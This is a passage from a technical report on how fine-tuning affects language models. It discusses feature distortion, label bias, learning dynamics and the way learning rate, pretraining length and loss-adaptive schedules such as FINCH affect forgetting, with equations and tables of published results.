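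Under plain gradient descent at a constant learning rate, the weight needs about 17 times as many steps to grow from 2 to 5 as from 0 to 2, because the slope of the loss shrinks as the weight grows. If it reached 2 after 10 epochs, it would need roughly 170 more to reach 5. AdamW rescales the gradients, which reduces this slowdown.

The example depends on the genuine evidence staying at +3 while the shortcut grows. If both grew by a factor of 2.5, the outside margin would be $7.5 - 5 = +2.5$ and the answer would stay right. Extra epochs flip answers only when the shortcut grows by a larger factor than the evidence, which is most likely when the training set has no counterexamples. The loss has a steep slope on a counterexample that the model gets wrong, so training on it pushes the shortcut's weight back down. That would fit Bandel and colleagues' finding that longer training on all of MNLI,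 which includes counterexamples, improved accuracy on HANS.

There is good evidence that margins grow in real models. Tomihari and Sato (2024), in *Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective*, fine-tuned RoBERTa-base on RTE, which has about 2,500 training examples. The output layer's weights and scores kept growing as the training loss fell. After training, the model's confidence differed from its accuracy by 21 percentage points on average. Dividing all the scores by one constant cut the gap to 5 points. This division does not change which answer scores highest, so growth that scales all the evidence equally harms only the probabilities.

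Tomihari and Sato did not separate out the margin growth that came from shortcuts, so it is still a deduction that growing margins lead to flipped answers. Utama and colleagues saw flat HANS accuracy as they added epochs, but this doesn't rule out margin growth, because giving more weight to a shortcut that has already made an answer wrong doesn't change accuracy.

### A new output layer can distort the features

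In conventional fine-tuning, the new, random output layer works from the pretrained features, which are the activations that the rest of the network feeds into it. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, argue that training both at once can spoil good features. Their theory uses a model with two linear layers. A matrix $B$ turns the input $x$ into features, and the output weights $v$ turn those into a prediction, $v^\top B x$. For squared error on one example, the gradient with respect to $B$ is

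$$\nabla_B\,(v^\top B x - y)^2 = 2\,(v^\top B x - y)\,v\,x^\top$$

Let $u$ be a direction orthogonal to every training input $x$, so that $x^\top u = 0$. The gradient multiplied by $u$ is then zero, so no update changes $Bu$, the features of an input in that direction. Fine-tuning therefore changes features only in the directions that the training data cover. Kumar and colleagues call this feature distortion. The output layer adapts to the changed features but must also work with the unchanged ones.

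In a small example, each input has two coordinates, and the correct answer is their sum. The model has a single feature, $b_1x_1 + b_2x_2$. Pretraining has already set $b_1 = b_2 = 1$, so the feature equals the correct answer. The output weight $v$ starts at 0 and should be 1. In every fine-tuning example, $x_2$ is zero.

Gradient descent raises $v$ and $b_1$ together until their product is 1. With very small steps, $v^2 - b_1^2$ stays at its starting value of $-1$, so training ends at $v = 0.786$ and $b_1 = 1.272$. The model then fits the training data exactly. On an input that has only an $x_2$ coordinate, it predicts 0.786 times the correct value, since $b_2$ is still 1. If only $v$ had changed, it would have reached 1, and the model would have been right everywhere.

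A lower learning rate would not help here, since the calculation already assumes very small steps. Early stopping would make the outside prediction worse, because $v$ climbs steadily towards 0.786 and the prediction is further off at every earlier point.

Kumar and colleagues prove a general version. At every moment of training, the out-of-domain squared error $L_{\text{ood}}$ satisfies

$$\sqrt{L_{\text{ood}}} \;\ge\; \sqrt{\sigma_{\min}}\left(\frac{\cos\theta_{\max}}{\sqrt{k}}\cdot\frac{\min(\varphi,\;\varphi^2/\lVert w_\star\rVert)}{(1+\lVert w_\star\rVert)^2}-\epsilon\right)$$

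Here $\varphi$ measures how far the starting output layer is from the ideal one, $\epsilon$ is the error in the pretrained features, $k$ is the number of features, and $w_\star$ is the true rule. $\cos\theta_{\max}$ measures how much the features overlap with directions missing from the training data, and $\sigma_{\min}$ measures how much the outside data varies in the direction where it varies least.

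The proof relies on the output layer $v$ and the features $B$ changing together. Fine-tuning leaves the features unchanged in directions missing from the training data, so the model can be right there only if $v$ comes close to the ideal output layer. If $v$ starts far from the ideal, moving it that close also changes the features a lot along the training directions, which makes the model wrong there. The model therefore makes errors on some out-of-domain data whether or not $v$ gets close to the ideal.

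The remedy, which follows from $\varphi$, is to train the output layer first with everything else frozen, then train all the weights. Kumar and colleagues tried this on image classification, with training sets ranging from about 20,000 to over a million images. The table gives average accuracy over six in-domain and ten out-of-domain test sets.

| What they trained | In-domain | Out-of-domain |
|---|---|---|
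| Output layer only | 82.9 | 66.2 |
| All weights at once | 85.1 | 59.3 |
| Output layer, then all weights | 85.7 | 68.9 |

The gap was largest when the model was trained on sketches and tested on photographs, clip art and paintings, where full fine-tuning scored 55.5% and training only the output layer scored 79.7%. Full fine-tuning did better out-of-domain on two test sets built to resemble the training data closely, and in a separate test with worse pretrained features. As the theory predicts, stopping early didn't close the gap. Even when Kumar and colleagues chose the learning rate and stopping point by out-of-domain accuracy, full fine-tuning averaged 61.3%, against 67.1% for training only the output layer.

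Their measurements of the features support the theory less clearly. On a set of animal photographs, fine-tuning moved the features of in-domain images by 0.0188 on average and those of out-of-domain images by 0.0167. The out-of-domain features moved less, as predicted, but only by about 11%, whereas in the linear model the features in uncovered directions do not move at all. Training the output layer first made both movements almost 20 times smaller.

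None of these runs was few-shot. Kumar and colleagues note that a very small training set may not cover even the directions found in its own domain, in which case fine-tuning can also hurt in-domain accuracy. They cite earlier image experiments in which training only the output layer could be more accurate than full fine-tuning with very few examples, but full fine-tuning was more accurate on all 11 datasets once there were more than 30 examples per class.

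The output layer may not need to be fully trained before the other weights start to change. In image experiments in Yi Ren's thesis, *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), stopping the first stage, which trains only the output layer, at about 85% accuracy often gave better final results than finishing it. Ren argues that some change in the features helps the model adapt. The error that remains after the first stage limits how much the features can change, so they barely change if the output layer is already nearly perfect.

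Tomihari and Sato extended the question to language models, using RoBERTa-base and 13 text-classification datasets. They report that training the output layer first improved accuracy in-domain and out-of-domain and made the features move less. With LoRA on RTE, the average movement fell from 10.6 to 4.6.

Tomihari and Sato found a second reason why it works. Training the output layer alone made its weights about 40 times larger on RTE, and with larger output weights, a small change in the features can produce a large change in the scores. When they enlarged those weights artificially, the features changed even less. In their approximation, the change in the features is also proportional to the learning rate.

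Pattern-based fine-tuning has no randomly initialized layer, so it should distort the pretrained features less. It resembles a variant that Kumar and colleagues suggest for CLIP, a model that links images with text, in which the output layer starts from the classifier CLIP provides before fine-tuning. Tomihari and Sato cite work by Malladi and colleagues suggesting that pattern-based fine-tuning behaves much like a linear approximation around the pretrained weights. Ren's thesis likewise describes features as almost static in much language-model fine-tuning.

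Utama and colleagues' pattern-based models lost accuracy on challenge sets even without a randomly initialized output layer. RoBERTa-large with a new classifier layer scored only 2.2 points lower on HANS and 0.3 points lower on the Scramble Test than the pattern-based version. The random layer seems to have added slightly to the loss, but most of it occurred without one.

### Pushing one label changes answers elsewhere

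A model can also fail on outside data because it gives nearly every input the same label. Chen and colleagues measure this with a quantity they call prediction bias:

$$\text{PB} = \left|\frac{T_1 - T_2}{T_1 + T_2} - \frac{D_1 - D_2}{D_1 + D_2}\right|$$

$T_1$ and $T_2$ count how often the model predicts its most and least common labels, and $D_1$ and $D_2$ count how often each of those is the correct label. On balanced data, a score of 0 means the model predicts both labels equally often, and 1 means it never predicts one of them. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on SNLI at a learning rate of $10^{-5}$ and averaged five runs.

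| SNLI examples | SNLI accuracy | SNLI bias | MNLI accuracy | MNLI bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35.3 | 0.65 | 33.0 | 0.95 |
| about 55 | 48.5 | 0.20 | 34.8 | 0.92 |
| about 275 | 63.2 | 0.08 | 37.6 | 0.95 |
| about 2,750 | 77.6 | 0.06 | 55.4 | 0.45 |
| about 5,500 | 80.3 | 0.06 | 58.8 | 0.34 |

With 275 examples, the model predicted labels in nearly the right proportions on SNLI, but on MNLI it still predicted one label far more often than another. Fine-tuning corrected the label balance on SNLI long before it did on MNLI. Forgetting doesn't explain the imbalance on MNLI, because accuracy there started at chance and rose as the training set grew. The starting bias may come as much from the new classifier's random weights as from pretraining.

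Label bias can also create false gains. When Chen and colleagues trained RoBERTa on about 36 question pairs from QQP, its accuracy at identifying paraphrases among sentence pairs from Twitter rose from 18.9% to 81.1%. But 18.9% of the Twitter pairs are paraphrases and 81.1% are not. The accuracies and bias scores are exactly what a model would get by always answering "paraphrase" before training and always answering "not a paraphrase" afterwards.

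Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, offer a way to calculate how such a push spreads. They ask how one update step on input $x$ with correct answer $y$ changes the model's probabilities on another input $x'$. For an answer of one token, which is all that a label word needs, *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) writes their result in a form equivalent to

$$\Delta \log \pi(\cdot \mid x') \approx -\eta\; A(x')\; K(x', x)\; \big(\pi(\cdot \mid x) - e_y\big)$$

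The last factor is the model's error on the training example, with $e_y$ equal to 1 for the correct token and 0 for all others. $K$ measures how similarly the two inputs' scores respond to changes in the weights. $A$ keeps the probabilities summing to one, and $\eta$ is the learning rate. With only two possible answers, the formula reduces to

$$\Delta m' \approx \eta\,(1-p)\,\kappa$$

where $m'$ is the margin on the outside item, $p$ is the probability of the right answer on the training item, and $\kappa$ is the dot product of the two margins' gradients. If $\kappa$ is negative, each step that helps the training item hurts the outside one. In the shortcut example above, $\kappa$ is $-1$, so the outside item loses exactly as much margin as the training item gains. *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025) notes that, in Ren and Sutherland's tests,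 one example's relative influence on others stayed roughly stable during fine-tuning.

The factor $1-p$ also helps explain Chen and colleagues' results. If a model starts by giving "Yes" a probability of 0.1 on every pair, the factor is 0.9 for a training example labelled "Yes" and only 0.1 for one labelled "No". A balanced batch therefore moves the model towards "Yes" until the errors on the training examples even out. Chen and colleagues found that models first adjust their behaviour on the labels they had rarely predicted. This process does not ensure that the two labels balance on a different dataset, where the same weights may give systematically higher scores to one of them.

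Ren and Sutherland tested their analysis on longer answers, in experiments described in Ren's thesis. They fine-tuned models of 0.4 to 2.8 billion parameters on 5,000 prompts with preferred responses, for several epochs. For 500 of those prompts, they tracked the probabilities of the training response and of other responses. The training response became more likely throughout. Rephrased versions of it became more likely at first and then less likely, while scrambled, ungrammatical versions became less likely from the start.

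The rise and fall in a similar answer's probability comes from the softmax. Suppose that a small step raises the trained answer's score by 1 unit and a similar answer's score by half a unit, and leaves other scores unchanged. Each answer's log-probability changes by its own score change minus the probability-weighted average score change. If both answers start at a probability of 0.1, that average is 0.15, and the similar answer's log-probability rises by 0.35. Once the trained answer has reached 0.8, with the similar answer at 0.1, the average is 0.85, and the same kind of step lowers the similar answer's log-probability by 0.35. Extra epochs can therefore reverse an improvement from earlier epochs, even without a shortcut.

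By contrast, the probability of responses to other training prompts kept rising, although they didn't answer the question. Ren and Sutherland suggest that this could lead a model to answer one question with facts or phrases from the answer to another, and that this may cause some false statements after fine-tuning.

In pattern-based classification, the answer to another training example is often also "Yes". Inputs that share a template are likely to have similar gradients, so training the model to answer "Yes" on one pair should raise the probability of "Yes" on many others, including HANS pairs where it is wrong. This prediction goes beyond what Ren and Sutherland measured. They tracked probabilities instead of accuracy, and Ren's thesis warns that a model's confidence can change without its ability changing.

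## How does the learning rate affect what is lost?

With AdamW, the learning rate limits how far the weights can travel. One step changes a weight by

$$\Delta\theta = -\eta\,\frac{\hat m}{\sqrt{\hat v}+\epsilon}$$

Here $\hat m$ is a running average of the weight's gradient, $\hat v$ is a running average of the gradient squared, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant, usually $10^{-8}$. When the gradient stays the same from step to step, the fraction is almost exactly 1 or −1, and the weight moves by $\eta$. A sudden large gradient can make the fraction larger than 1, so the learning rate times the number of steps is only an approximate upper limit on a weight's total movement.

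Forty steps at $10^{-5}$, as in Mosbach and colleagues' 16-example runs, can move a weight by at most about $4 \times 10^{-4}$, the same as four steps at $10^{-4}$. BERT's weights start pretraining with a standard deviation of 0.02, so this is about 2% of a typical starting value. The table gives the maximum for some of the runs described so far, calculated without warm-up and with decaying schedules ending at zero. Decaying to zero halves the maximum.

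| Run | Learning rate | Steps | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosbach and colleagues, 16 examples | $10^{-5}$ | 40 | 0.0004 |
| Mosbach and colleagues, 128 examples | $10^{-5}$ | 160 | 0.0016 |
| O'Neill and colleagues, 5,000 examples, batch size 16 | $3 \times 10^{-5}$, decaying | 313 | 0.0047 |
| Bandel and colleagues, all of MNLI, six epochs | $2 \times 10^{-5}$, decaying | 73,632 | 0.74 |

The last ceiling is far larger than most weights. Weights move much less than that in a run that long, because gradients from different batches often point in opposite directions and cancel.

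Because steps can cancel, two runs with the same ceiling can also move a weight different distances. If the direction of each step were random, the typical distance would grow with the square root of the number of steps. Forty steps at $10^{-5}$ would then move a weight about $6 \times 10^{-5}$, and four steps at $10^{-4}$ would move it about $2 \times 10^{-4}$, three times as far. If the gradient never changed, both runs would finish in the same place. Real training falls somewhere between these extremes, so experiments are needed to show whether a few large steps do more harm than many small ones.

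### The same training loss at different rates

A model trained at a low learning rate may forget less only because it has learned less. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, controlled for this by comparing runs at equal training loss. They fine-tuned four models of about 1 billion parameters each (OLMo 1, OLMo 2, Hubble and Gemma 3) on Anthropic-HH, a dataset of conversations with an assistant. They used AdamW, a batch size of 256 and a range of learning rates, each held constant after 20 steps of warm-up. Training continued until the validation loss stopped improving, or for 30,000 steps.

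Throughout each run, they measured average accuracy on six multiple-choice tests of science knowledge and common sense. They call this the out-of-distribution score, but in this report's terms it measures retention, because the tests have little to do with following instructions.

Every run lost some accuracy. At any given training loss, higher learning rates gave lower scores on the six tests for all four models. Part of the drop from the original models could come from the test format, because Rofin and colleagues wrapped the questions in a chat template for the fine-tuned models but not for the original ones. That can't explain the differences between learning rates, since the template was the same for all the fine-tuned models. On Tülu 3, a second instruction dataset, most of the forgetting happened at the very start of training, and scores then stayed fairly stable while the training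 loss kept falling.

These runs were long, with the first check of validation loss coming after 500 steps, or 128,000 examples counting repeats. Rofin and colleagues also didn't test on challenge sets like HANS. A low learning rate might preserve general knowledge and still let the model learn a shortcut, if the shortcut is the easiest way to lower the training loss.

To see what changed inside the models, Rofin and colleagues measured representation drift with the mean principal angle. They ran the same inputs through the original and fine-tuned models and recorded the activations at one layer. For each model, they found the $k$ directions along which the activations varied most, and stored them as the rows of a matrix $Q$. The mean angle between the two sets of directions is

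$$\text{MPA} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \arccos\big(\sigma_i(Q_{\text{base}}\,Q_{\text{FT}}^{\top})\big)$$

where $\sigma_i$ is the $i$-th singular value of the product. The result is 0 if both models use the same subspace and $\pi/2$, or 90 degrees, if the two subspaces are perpendicular. With $k = 1$, it is just the angle between the two main directions. Doubling every activation would leave it unchanged, so it can miss some kinds of drift. On Gemma 3, however, it agreed almost perfectly with a second measure based on sparse autoencoders, which are networks that break activations down into more interpretable features.

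At equal training loss, higher learning rates produced larger angles. Most of the difference appeared early. The angles rose rapidly in the first steps and were already larger at higher learning rates, although the training losses were still similar. The angles then grew more slowly.

### Why larger steps cost more

Rofin and colleagues looked for the cause in the first 100 steps. For each update from $\theta_t$ to $\theta_{t+1}$, they measured the loss and the angle at points along the straight line between the two sets of weights. On average, the loss was a convex function of the distance moved, falling quickly at first and then levelling off. The angle grew almost in proportion to the distance. The last part of a large step therefore causes about as much drift as the first part but reduces the loss by less.

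Suppose that a step of size $h$ lowers the loss by $h - h^2/2$ and rotates the features by $h$, in arbitrary units. The table shows what it takes to lower the loss by 4.5 in total, assuming that these formulas hold at every step and that the rotations add up.

| Step size | Fall in loss per step | Steps needed | Total rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.5 | 9 | 9.0 |
| 0.2 | 0.18 | 25 | 5.0 |
| 0.02 | 0.0198 | about 227 | 4.5 |

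A step size of 1.0 rotates the features 1.8 times as much as a step size of 0.2 for the same total fall in loss. Cutting the step size from 0.2 to 0.02 reduces the remaining rotation by only about a tenth and takes nine times as many steps. If real models behave this way, lowering the learning rate helps a lot when the steps are large enough to overshoot, and very little when they are smaller.

The same arithmetic applies to the two runs with equal ceilings, four steps of 1.0 and forty steps of 0.1. Both rotate the features by 4, but the small steps lower the loss by 3.8 and the large steps by only 2. The run with small steps could match the loss of the other run after 21 steps and stop there, with about half the rotation. A low rate therefore protects the model best when training stops once the model has learned enough.

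How large is "large"? That depends on the curvature of the loss. Sharpness is the loss's curvature in its steepest direction, or more exactly the largest eigenvalue of its matrix of second derivatives. For a single weight $w$ with loss $\frac{1}{2}sw^2$, the sharpness is $s$, and one step of plain gradient descent gives

$$w \leftarrow (1 - \eta s)\,w$$

With a learning rate of 0.1 and a sharpness of 5, each step halves $w$. With a sharpness of 15, each step overshoots zero and leaves $w$ half as far from it on the other side. With a sharpness of 25, each step leaves $w$ 1.5 times as far from zero as before, so training diverges. This happens whenever the sharpness exceeds $2/\eta$, which is 20 here.

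A step lowers this loss by $\frac{g^2}{s}(h - h^2/2)$, where $g$ is the gradient and $h = \eta s$. The step size in the earlier example is the learning rate times the sharpness, so doubling either causes the same amount of overshoot. Rofin and colleagues found this pattern in OLMo. When they kept the fine-tuning rate fixed and started from later, sharper pretraining checkpoints, the updates overshot more and the angle grew faster, as it had when they raised the rate.

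### A small model of forgetting

Rofin and colleagues reproduced the effect in a diagonal linear network, which predicts from 100 input features. The network multiplies each feature by a weight $w_i = u_iv_i$, and training adjusts $u_i$ and $v_i$ separately. The correct weights for pretraining are nonzero on features 23 to 66, and those for fine-tuning are nonzero on features 0 to 45. There are fewer fine-tuning examples than features, so many sets of weights fit the examples perfectly.

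In one experiment, a network started from the pretraining solution and was trained on new data to almost zero loss at different learning rates. It stayed close to its starting weights at small learning rates, but at large ones it lost much of the weight on features needed only for pretraining.

A short calculation shows one way in which step size matters here. If $g$ is the gradient with respect to $w_i$, an update changes $u_i$ by $-\eta g v_i$ and $v_i$ by $-\eta g u_i$. Expanding the squares gives

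$$u_i^2 - v_i^2 \;\leftarrow\; (1 - \eta^2 g^2)\,(u_i^2 - v_i^2)$$

As in the earlier example of feature distortion, very small steps leave this difference unchanged, so it preserves some information about the starting point. Larger steps shrink it. If $g$ stays at 1, ten steps at a rate of 0.1 shrink it by about 10%, while a hundred steps at 0.01 shrink it by only 1%. As the difference shrinks, training increasingly favours solutions that use few features, dropping those that the new data do not need. Rofin and colleagues cite a theoretical result of this kind by Even and colleagues, in which large steps act as though the network had started from smaller weights.

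This network is far simpler than a language model and trains without Adam, but it shows that two runs can fit the same examples equally well and still differ in what they have kept.

### Longer pretraining makes models easier to damage

The same fine-tuning learning rate can do more harm to a model that has had more pretraining. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, fine-tuned checkpoints of the 1-billion-parameter OLMo model from different points in its pretraining. They tuned the learning rate for each checkpoint by its in-domain score. Before fine-tuning, the model kept improving as it trained on more text. After fine-tuning on Anthropic-HH, the checkpoint that had seen 3 trillion tokens did worse than the one that had seen 2.3 trillion, by up to 3% on an instruction-following test and about 2% on ARC, a set of science questions.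 They call this effect catastrophic overtraining.

Springer and colleagues did not see this effect in the 7-billion-parameter OLMo model trained on up to 3 trillion tokens. That is only about 430 tokens per parameter, compared with more than 2,000 for the smaller model. Llama-3-8B, trained on 15 trillion tokens, is close to the smaller model's ratio, although nobody has established that this ratio determines whether the effect occurs.

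The OLMo checkpoints came from a single pretraining run, so the later ones also had a lower learning rate. To remove this difference, Springer and colleagues pretrained their own models, with 15 to 90 million parameters, on 4 to 128 billion tokens, and decayed the learning rate to zero in every run. When they added random noise of a given size to the weights, predictions of ordinary web text worsened more in the models with more pretraining. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate had the same effect, and higher rates did more damage.

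Springer and colleagues analyse a two-layer linear network that learns features one by one, from strongest to weakest. An estimate of the effect of noise in the weights shows why extra training can do harm. If the two layers share each feature's strength equally, learning a feature of strength $\sigma$ removes $\sigma^2$ from the pretraining error. But it also makes the network more sensitive to noise, adding about $2d\gamma^2\sigma$ to the error after noise, where $d$ is the width of the layers and $\gamma$ the size of the noise. With $d = 100$ and $\gamma = 0.1$, the added error is $2\sigma$. A feature of strength 3 is still worth learning, since it removes 9 and adds 6. A feature of strength 1 removes 1 and adds 2, so learning it leaves the network worse after noise. More noise raises the strength a feature needs to be worth learning, so the harm starts earlier in pretraining.

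A lower learning rate during fine-tuning can offset this sensitivity, but the model may then learn the new task less well. When the rate was tuned for in-domain performance, longer pretraining eventually worsened the small models' predictions of web text after fine-tuning on mathematics, code, film reviews and RTE. In-domain performance also eventually got worse on RTE and a question-classification dataset. Web-text prediction and in-domain performance can both keep improving if the best fine-tuning rate falls quickly as pretraining gets longer, but at least one gets worse if that rate falls slowly or not at all.

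Rofin and colleagues attribute the extra sensitivity to the decay of the learning rate during pretraining. In plain gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$, sharpness tends to rise until it reaches $2/\eta$ and then stay near that value, so lowering the rate allows sharpness to rise further. They estimated sharpness in five language models by adding noise of about $10^{-5}$ to each weight, roughly the size of one AdamW step in the few-shot experiments, and measuring how much the predictions changed. In the two models whose pretraining rate stayed constant for most of the run, sharpness stayed flat, then rose steeply once the rate began to fall. For one of them, SmolLM3-3B, they also plotted forgetting after 500 fine-tuning steps, and it jumped at the same point.

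The timing suggests that lowering the learning rate increases sharpness, but a direct test did not confirm this. Rofin and colleagues continued SmolLM3's pretraining for 2,000 steps, once at a constant rate and once with the rate falling to zero over the second half. Sharpness was similar in both runs and, if anything, fell slightly. They suspect that the run was too short or that a change of training data interfered. Springer and colleagues' controlled models also don't fit a simple version of this explanation, because all of them ended with a rate of zero and the ones with longer pretraining were still more sensitive. However, the longer runs spent more steps at low rates, which might have given sharpness more time to build up.

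This is a reason not to reuse a learning rate for few-shot fine-tuning just because it worked on an older model. RoBERTa-large and a recent model with far more pretraining may respond very differently to 40 steps at $10^{-5}$.

### How much does a lower rate cost?

The clearest scores come from *SFT Doesn't Always Hurt General Capabilities* (2026). Lin, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned three models on MedCalc, a set of 10,100 medical calculations (such as a patient's stroke-risk score from a short note) with worked solutions. For each run, they kept the checkpoint with the best MedCalc score and measured its average score on mathematics, coding and following instructions. The table compares two learning rates.

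| Model | MedCalc, $10^{-6}$ | MedCalc, $5 \times 10^{-6}$ | General, $10^{-6}$ | General, $5 \times 10^{-6}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 49.5 | 54.6 | 62.0 | 33.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 54.8 | 57.8 | 78.4 | 54.3 |
| Gemma3-4B | 55.9 | 55.1 | 67.3 | 26.6 |
| Average | 53.4 | 55.8 | 69.2 | 38.1 |

The higher rate raised the MedCalc score by 2.4 points but lowered general ability by 31 points. For Gemma, it didn't improve the MedCalc score at all. The lower rate also did some harm. When Lin and colleagues averaged the weights of the Gemma model trained at $10^{-6}$ with its original weights, the averaged model's general score was 76.4, so fine-tuning had probably lowered Gemma's score by at least nine points.

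Training at a low rate also takes more epochs. At $10^{-6}$, Gemma's MedCalc score peaked at around epoch 12. Even with batches as large as 256, twelve epochs would be 480 steps. At a constant rate, the ceiling on total movement would then be $4.8 \times 10^{-4}$, slightly higher than for 40 steps at $10^{-5}$. A rate that Lin and colleagues consider small can thus allow as much total movement as a rate ten times higher does in a few-shot run.

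Two of their results suggest that classification may tolerate higher rates. They also trained models on 49,000 pairs of shopping queries and products to judge how well each product matched the query. When the training answers contained a label without written reasoning, $5 \times 10^{-6}$ balanced the new task and general ability about as well as $10^{-6}$. The higher rate also reduced general ability less when they measured it with multiple-choice questions instead of mathematics and code. Few-shot inference experiments usually train on a single label word and score a choice between two answers, so they may not show losses like those in the table.

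Lin and colleagues offer a theoretical reason for both the benefit of small steps and the tolerance of label-only training. For a fixed improvement $\Delta$ on the new task, they bound the increase in loss on general text by

$$k_1\Delta + k_2\Delta^2\lambda$$

where $\lambda$ is the size of each step's change to the model's probabilities, and $k_1$ and $k_2$ depend on the model and the data. Smaller steps shrink only the second term. As in the convexity example, below some point a lower rate brings little further protection. They also show that the largest safe step shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{s}$, where $s$ is now the number of tokens per example that the model finds unlikely. Written reasoning with 100 such tokens would call for steps a tenth as large as an answer with one. These are statements about upper bounds, and they don't tell a user which learning rate to choose.

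For cases that need a higher rate, Lin and colleagues propose giving unlikely tokens less weight in the loss. At $5 \times 10^{-6}$, this raised the average general score from 38.1 to 50.2 and lowered the MedCalc score from 55.8 to 54.2. The method could be a poor fit for few-shot classification, because the unlikely labels it gives less weight may come from examples that contradict a shortcut.

### Rates chosen for validation loss

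If the only aim is a low validation loss, the best learning rates are much higher. O'Neill and colleagues found a best rate of about $3 \times 10^{-5}$ for full fine-tuning and $10^{-3}$ for LoRA in a sweep over nine models of 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, with 5,000 examples and one epoch. The best LoRA rate hardly changed with model size or family, and using $10^{-3}$ everywhere raised the loss by less than 0.01 nats compared with tuning each run separately. The best rate for full fine-tuning depended more on the data and was about twice as high for the datasets with the longest answers as for those with the shortest.

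O'Neill and colleagues did not choose these rates to preserve general ability. Their rate for full fine-tuning is six times the one at which Lin and colleagues' models lost so much of it. The two teams used different tasks, and Lin and colleagues trained for more epochs, so O'Neill and colleagues' rate may not cause the same damage. But validation loss on the new task does not measure that damage. It also varied little with the learning rate in the LoRA runs, where the rate explained at most 7% of the variation in final loss and the choice of dataset explained more than half. Joshi and colleagues measured retention directly in a sweep, and their results are relevant to choosing held-out data.

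LoRA's first step may change the model's weights by about as much as a full fine-tuning step, even though its learning rate is 33 times as high. The AdamW ceiling applies to the entries of LoRA's two thin matrices, while the model uses their product. O'Neill and colleagues used matrices of rank 64 and multiplied their product by 0.5. In a layer of width 4,096 with LoRA's usual starting values, the first step at $10^{-3}$ would change a typical weight by about $3.6 \times 10^{-5}$, which is close to a full fine-tuning step at $3 \times 10^{-5}$. This is a rough estimate for the first step only, but it shows why learning rates for the two methods aren't comparable.

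It also casts doubt on one of Lin and colleagues' comparisons. They ran LoRA at the same rates as full fine-tuning, $10^{-6}$ and $5 \times 10^{-6}$, and it averaged only 18% and 27% on MedCalc. These rates are 200 to 1,000 times lower than the best one in O'Neill and colleagues' sweep, so the added matrices probably barely trained. Gemma's general score with LoRA was 12.4% at both rates, identical to two decimal places, which looks more like an evaluation fault than forgetting. These results are therefore weak evidence of how much LoRA forgets at a suitable rate.

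### Rates that follow the loss

Most of the drift in Rofin and colleagues' runs came early, when the training loss was still high. A schedule that keeps the rate low during that period and raises it later might therefore avoid much of the damage. Prashant, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates*, tested such a schedule, which they call FINCH. It sets the rate at step $i$ to

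$$\eta_i = \min\left(\frac{\eta_{\text{base}}}{\sqrt{\bar{\mathcal{L}}_i + \varepsilon}},\; 5 \times 10^{-5}\right)$$

where $\bar{\mathcal{L}}_i$ is a running average of the training loss and $\varepsilon$ prevents division by zero. At a loss of 4, the rate is half of $\eta_{\text{base}}$. At a loss of 0.25, it is twice $\eta_{\text{base}}$.

The formula comes from a bound on how much one step of plain gradient descent can increase the loss on earlier tasks:

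$$\Delta\mathcal{L}_{\text{old}} \;\le\; C_1\,\eta\sqrt{\mathcal{L}} + C_2\,\eta^2\mathcal{L}$$

The model's error on the training examples limits the size of the gradient, and that error is at most proportional to the square root of the loss $\mathcal{L}$. A small gradient produces a small step, which can change the model's other answers only a little. Dividing the learning rate by $\sqrt{\mathcal{L}}$ keeps the main term of the bound on this change constant throughout the run.

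Prashant and colleagues tried the schedule on three tasks. In one, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3-8B learned facts about invented authors from 3,600 questions and answers. The table gives accuracy on the new facts and the average change, in points, on four general benchmarks.

| Method | Qwen3-4B, new facts | Qwen3-4B, general | Llama-3-8B, new facts | Llama-3-8B, general |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 53.5 | 0 | 52.8 | 0 |
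| Standard fine-tuning | 83.5 | −9.6 | 83.3 | −9.0 |
| Small learning rate | 65.8 | −1.5 | 69.5 | −1.4 |
| LoRA | 82.3 | −7.4 | 82.0 | −5.3 |
| FINCH | 83.3 | +0.1 | 84.3 | −1.2 |

FINCH learned the new facts about as well as standard fine-tuning and forgot much less. The results were similar on the other two tasks, chemistry questions and following instructions in Galician. Across the six combinations of model and task, the average changes add up to −61.9 points for standard fine-tuning and −3.9 for FINCH. Gains offset losses in these averages. For example, Llama's loss of 4.2 points on HellaSwag is partly offset by its gain of 2.2 on WinoGrande, which also tests common sense.

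The low scores for a small learning rate seem to contradict Lin and colleagues, whose models lost only 2.4 points on the new task. Training length may be part of the explanation. Prashant and colleagues trained for at most five epochs, but Lin and colleagues' Gemma model needed about twelve at its low rate, so five would be too few for a rate that low. Prashant and colleagues also chose the small rate as the highest one that lowered scores on general benchmarks by less than 2 points, whereas they chose the settings for standard fine-tuning by accuracy on the new task. New facts may also need larger changes to the weights than a new kind of calculation does.

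The theory doesn't fully explain why FINCH works, because the bound assumes plain gradient descent and the experiments used AdamW. AdamW already divides each gradient by its usual size, so its steps don't automatically become larger when the loss is high. This division also undoes most of the effect of capping the overall size of the gradient (gradient clipping), which Prashant and colleagues tested. On Qwen3-4B, lowering the cap from 1 to 0.01 had little effect, with accuracy on the new facts going from 83.5% to 81.8% and the general change from −9.6 to −8.3 points. Learning slowed sharply only at caps of 0.001 and below. With 4 billion weights, the typical gradient per weight is then around $10^{-8}$ or less, which is small enough for the $\epsilon$ in AdamW's formula to shrink the steps.

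FINCH may instead work as a long warm-up that ends once the model starts to fit the data. This would be consistent with Rofin and colleagues' finding that the first steps cause much of the drift. Comparing FINCH with an ordinary warm-up of the same length would show whether the rate needs to depend on the loss.

With a few dozen examples, the same rule could backfire. A model can fit 16 label words almost perfectly within a short run. At a loss of 0.01, FINCH would raise the learning rate to ten times $\eta_{\text{base}}$, or to its cap. The model would then take its largest steps when further training may mostly strengthen a shortcut.

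## What do batch size and the number of steps change?

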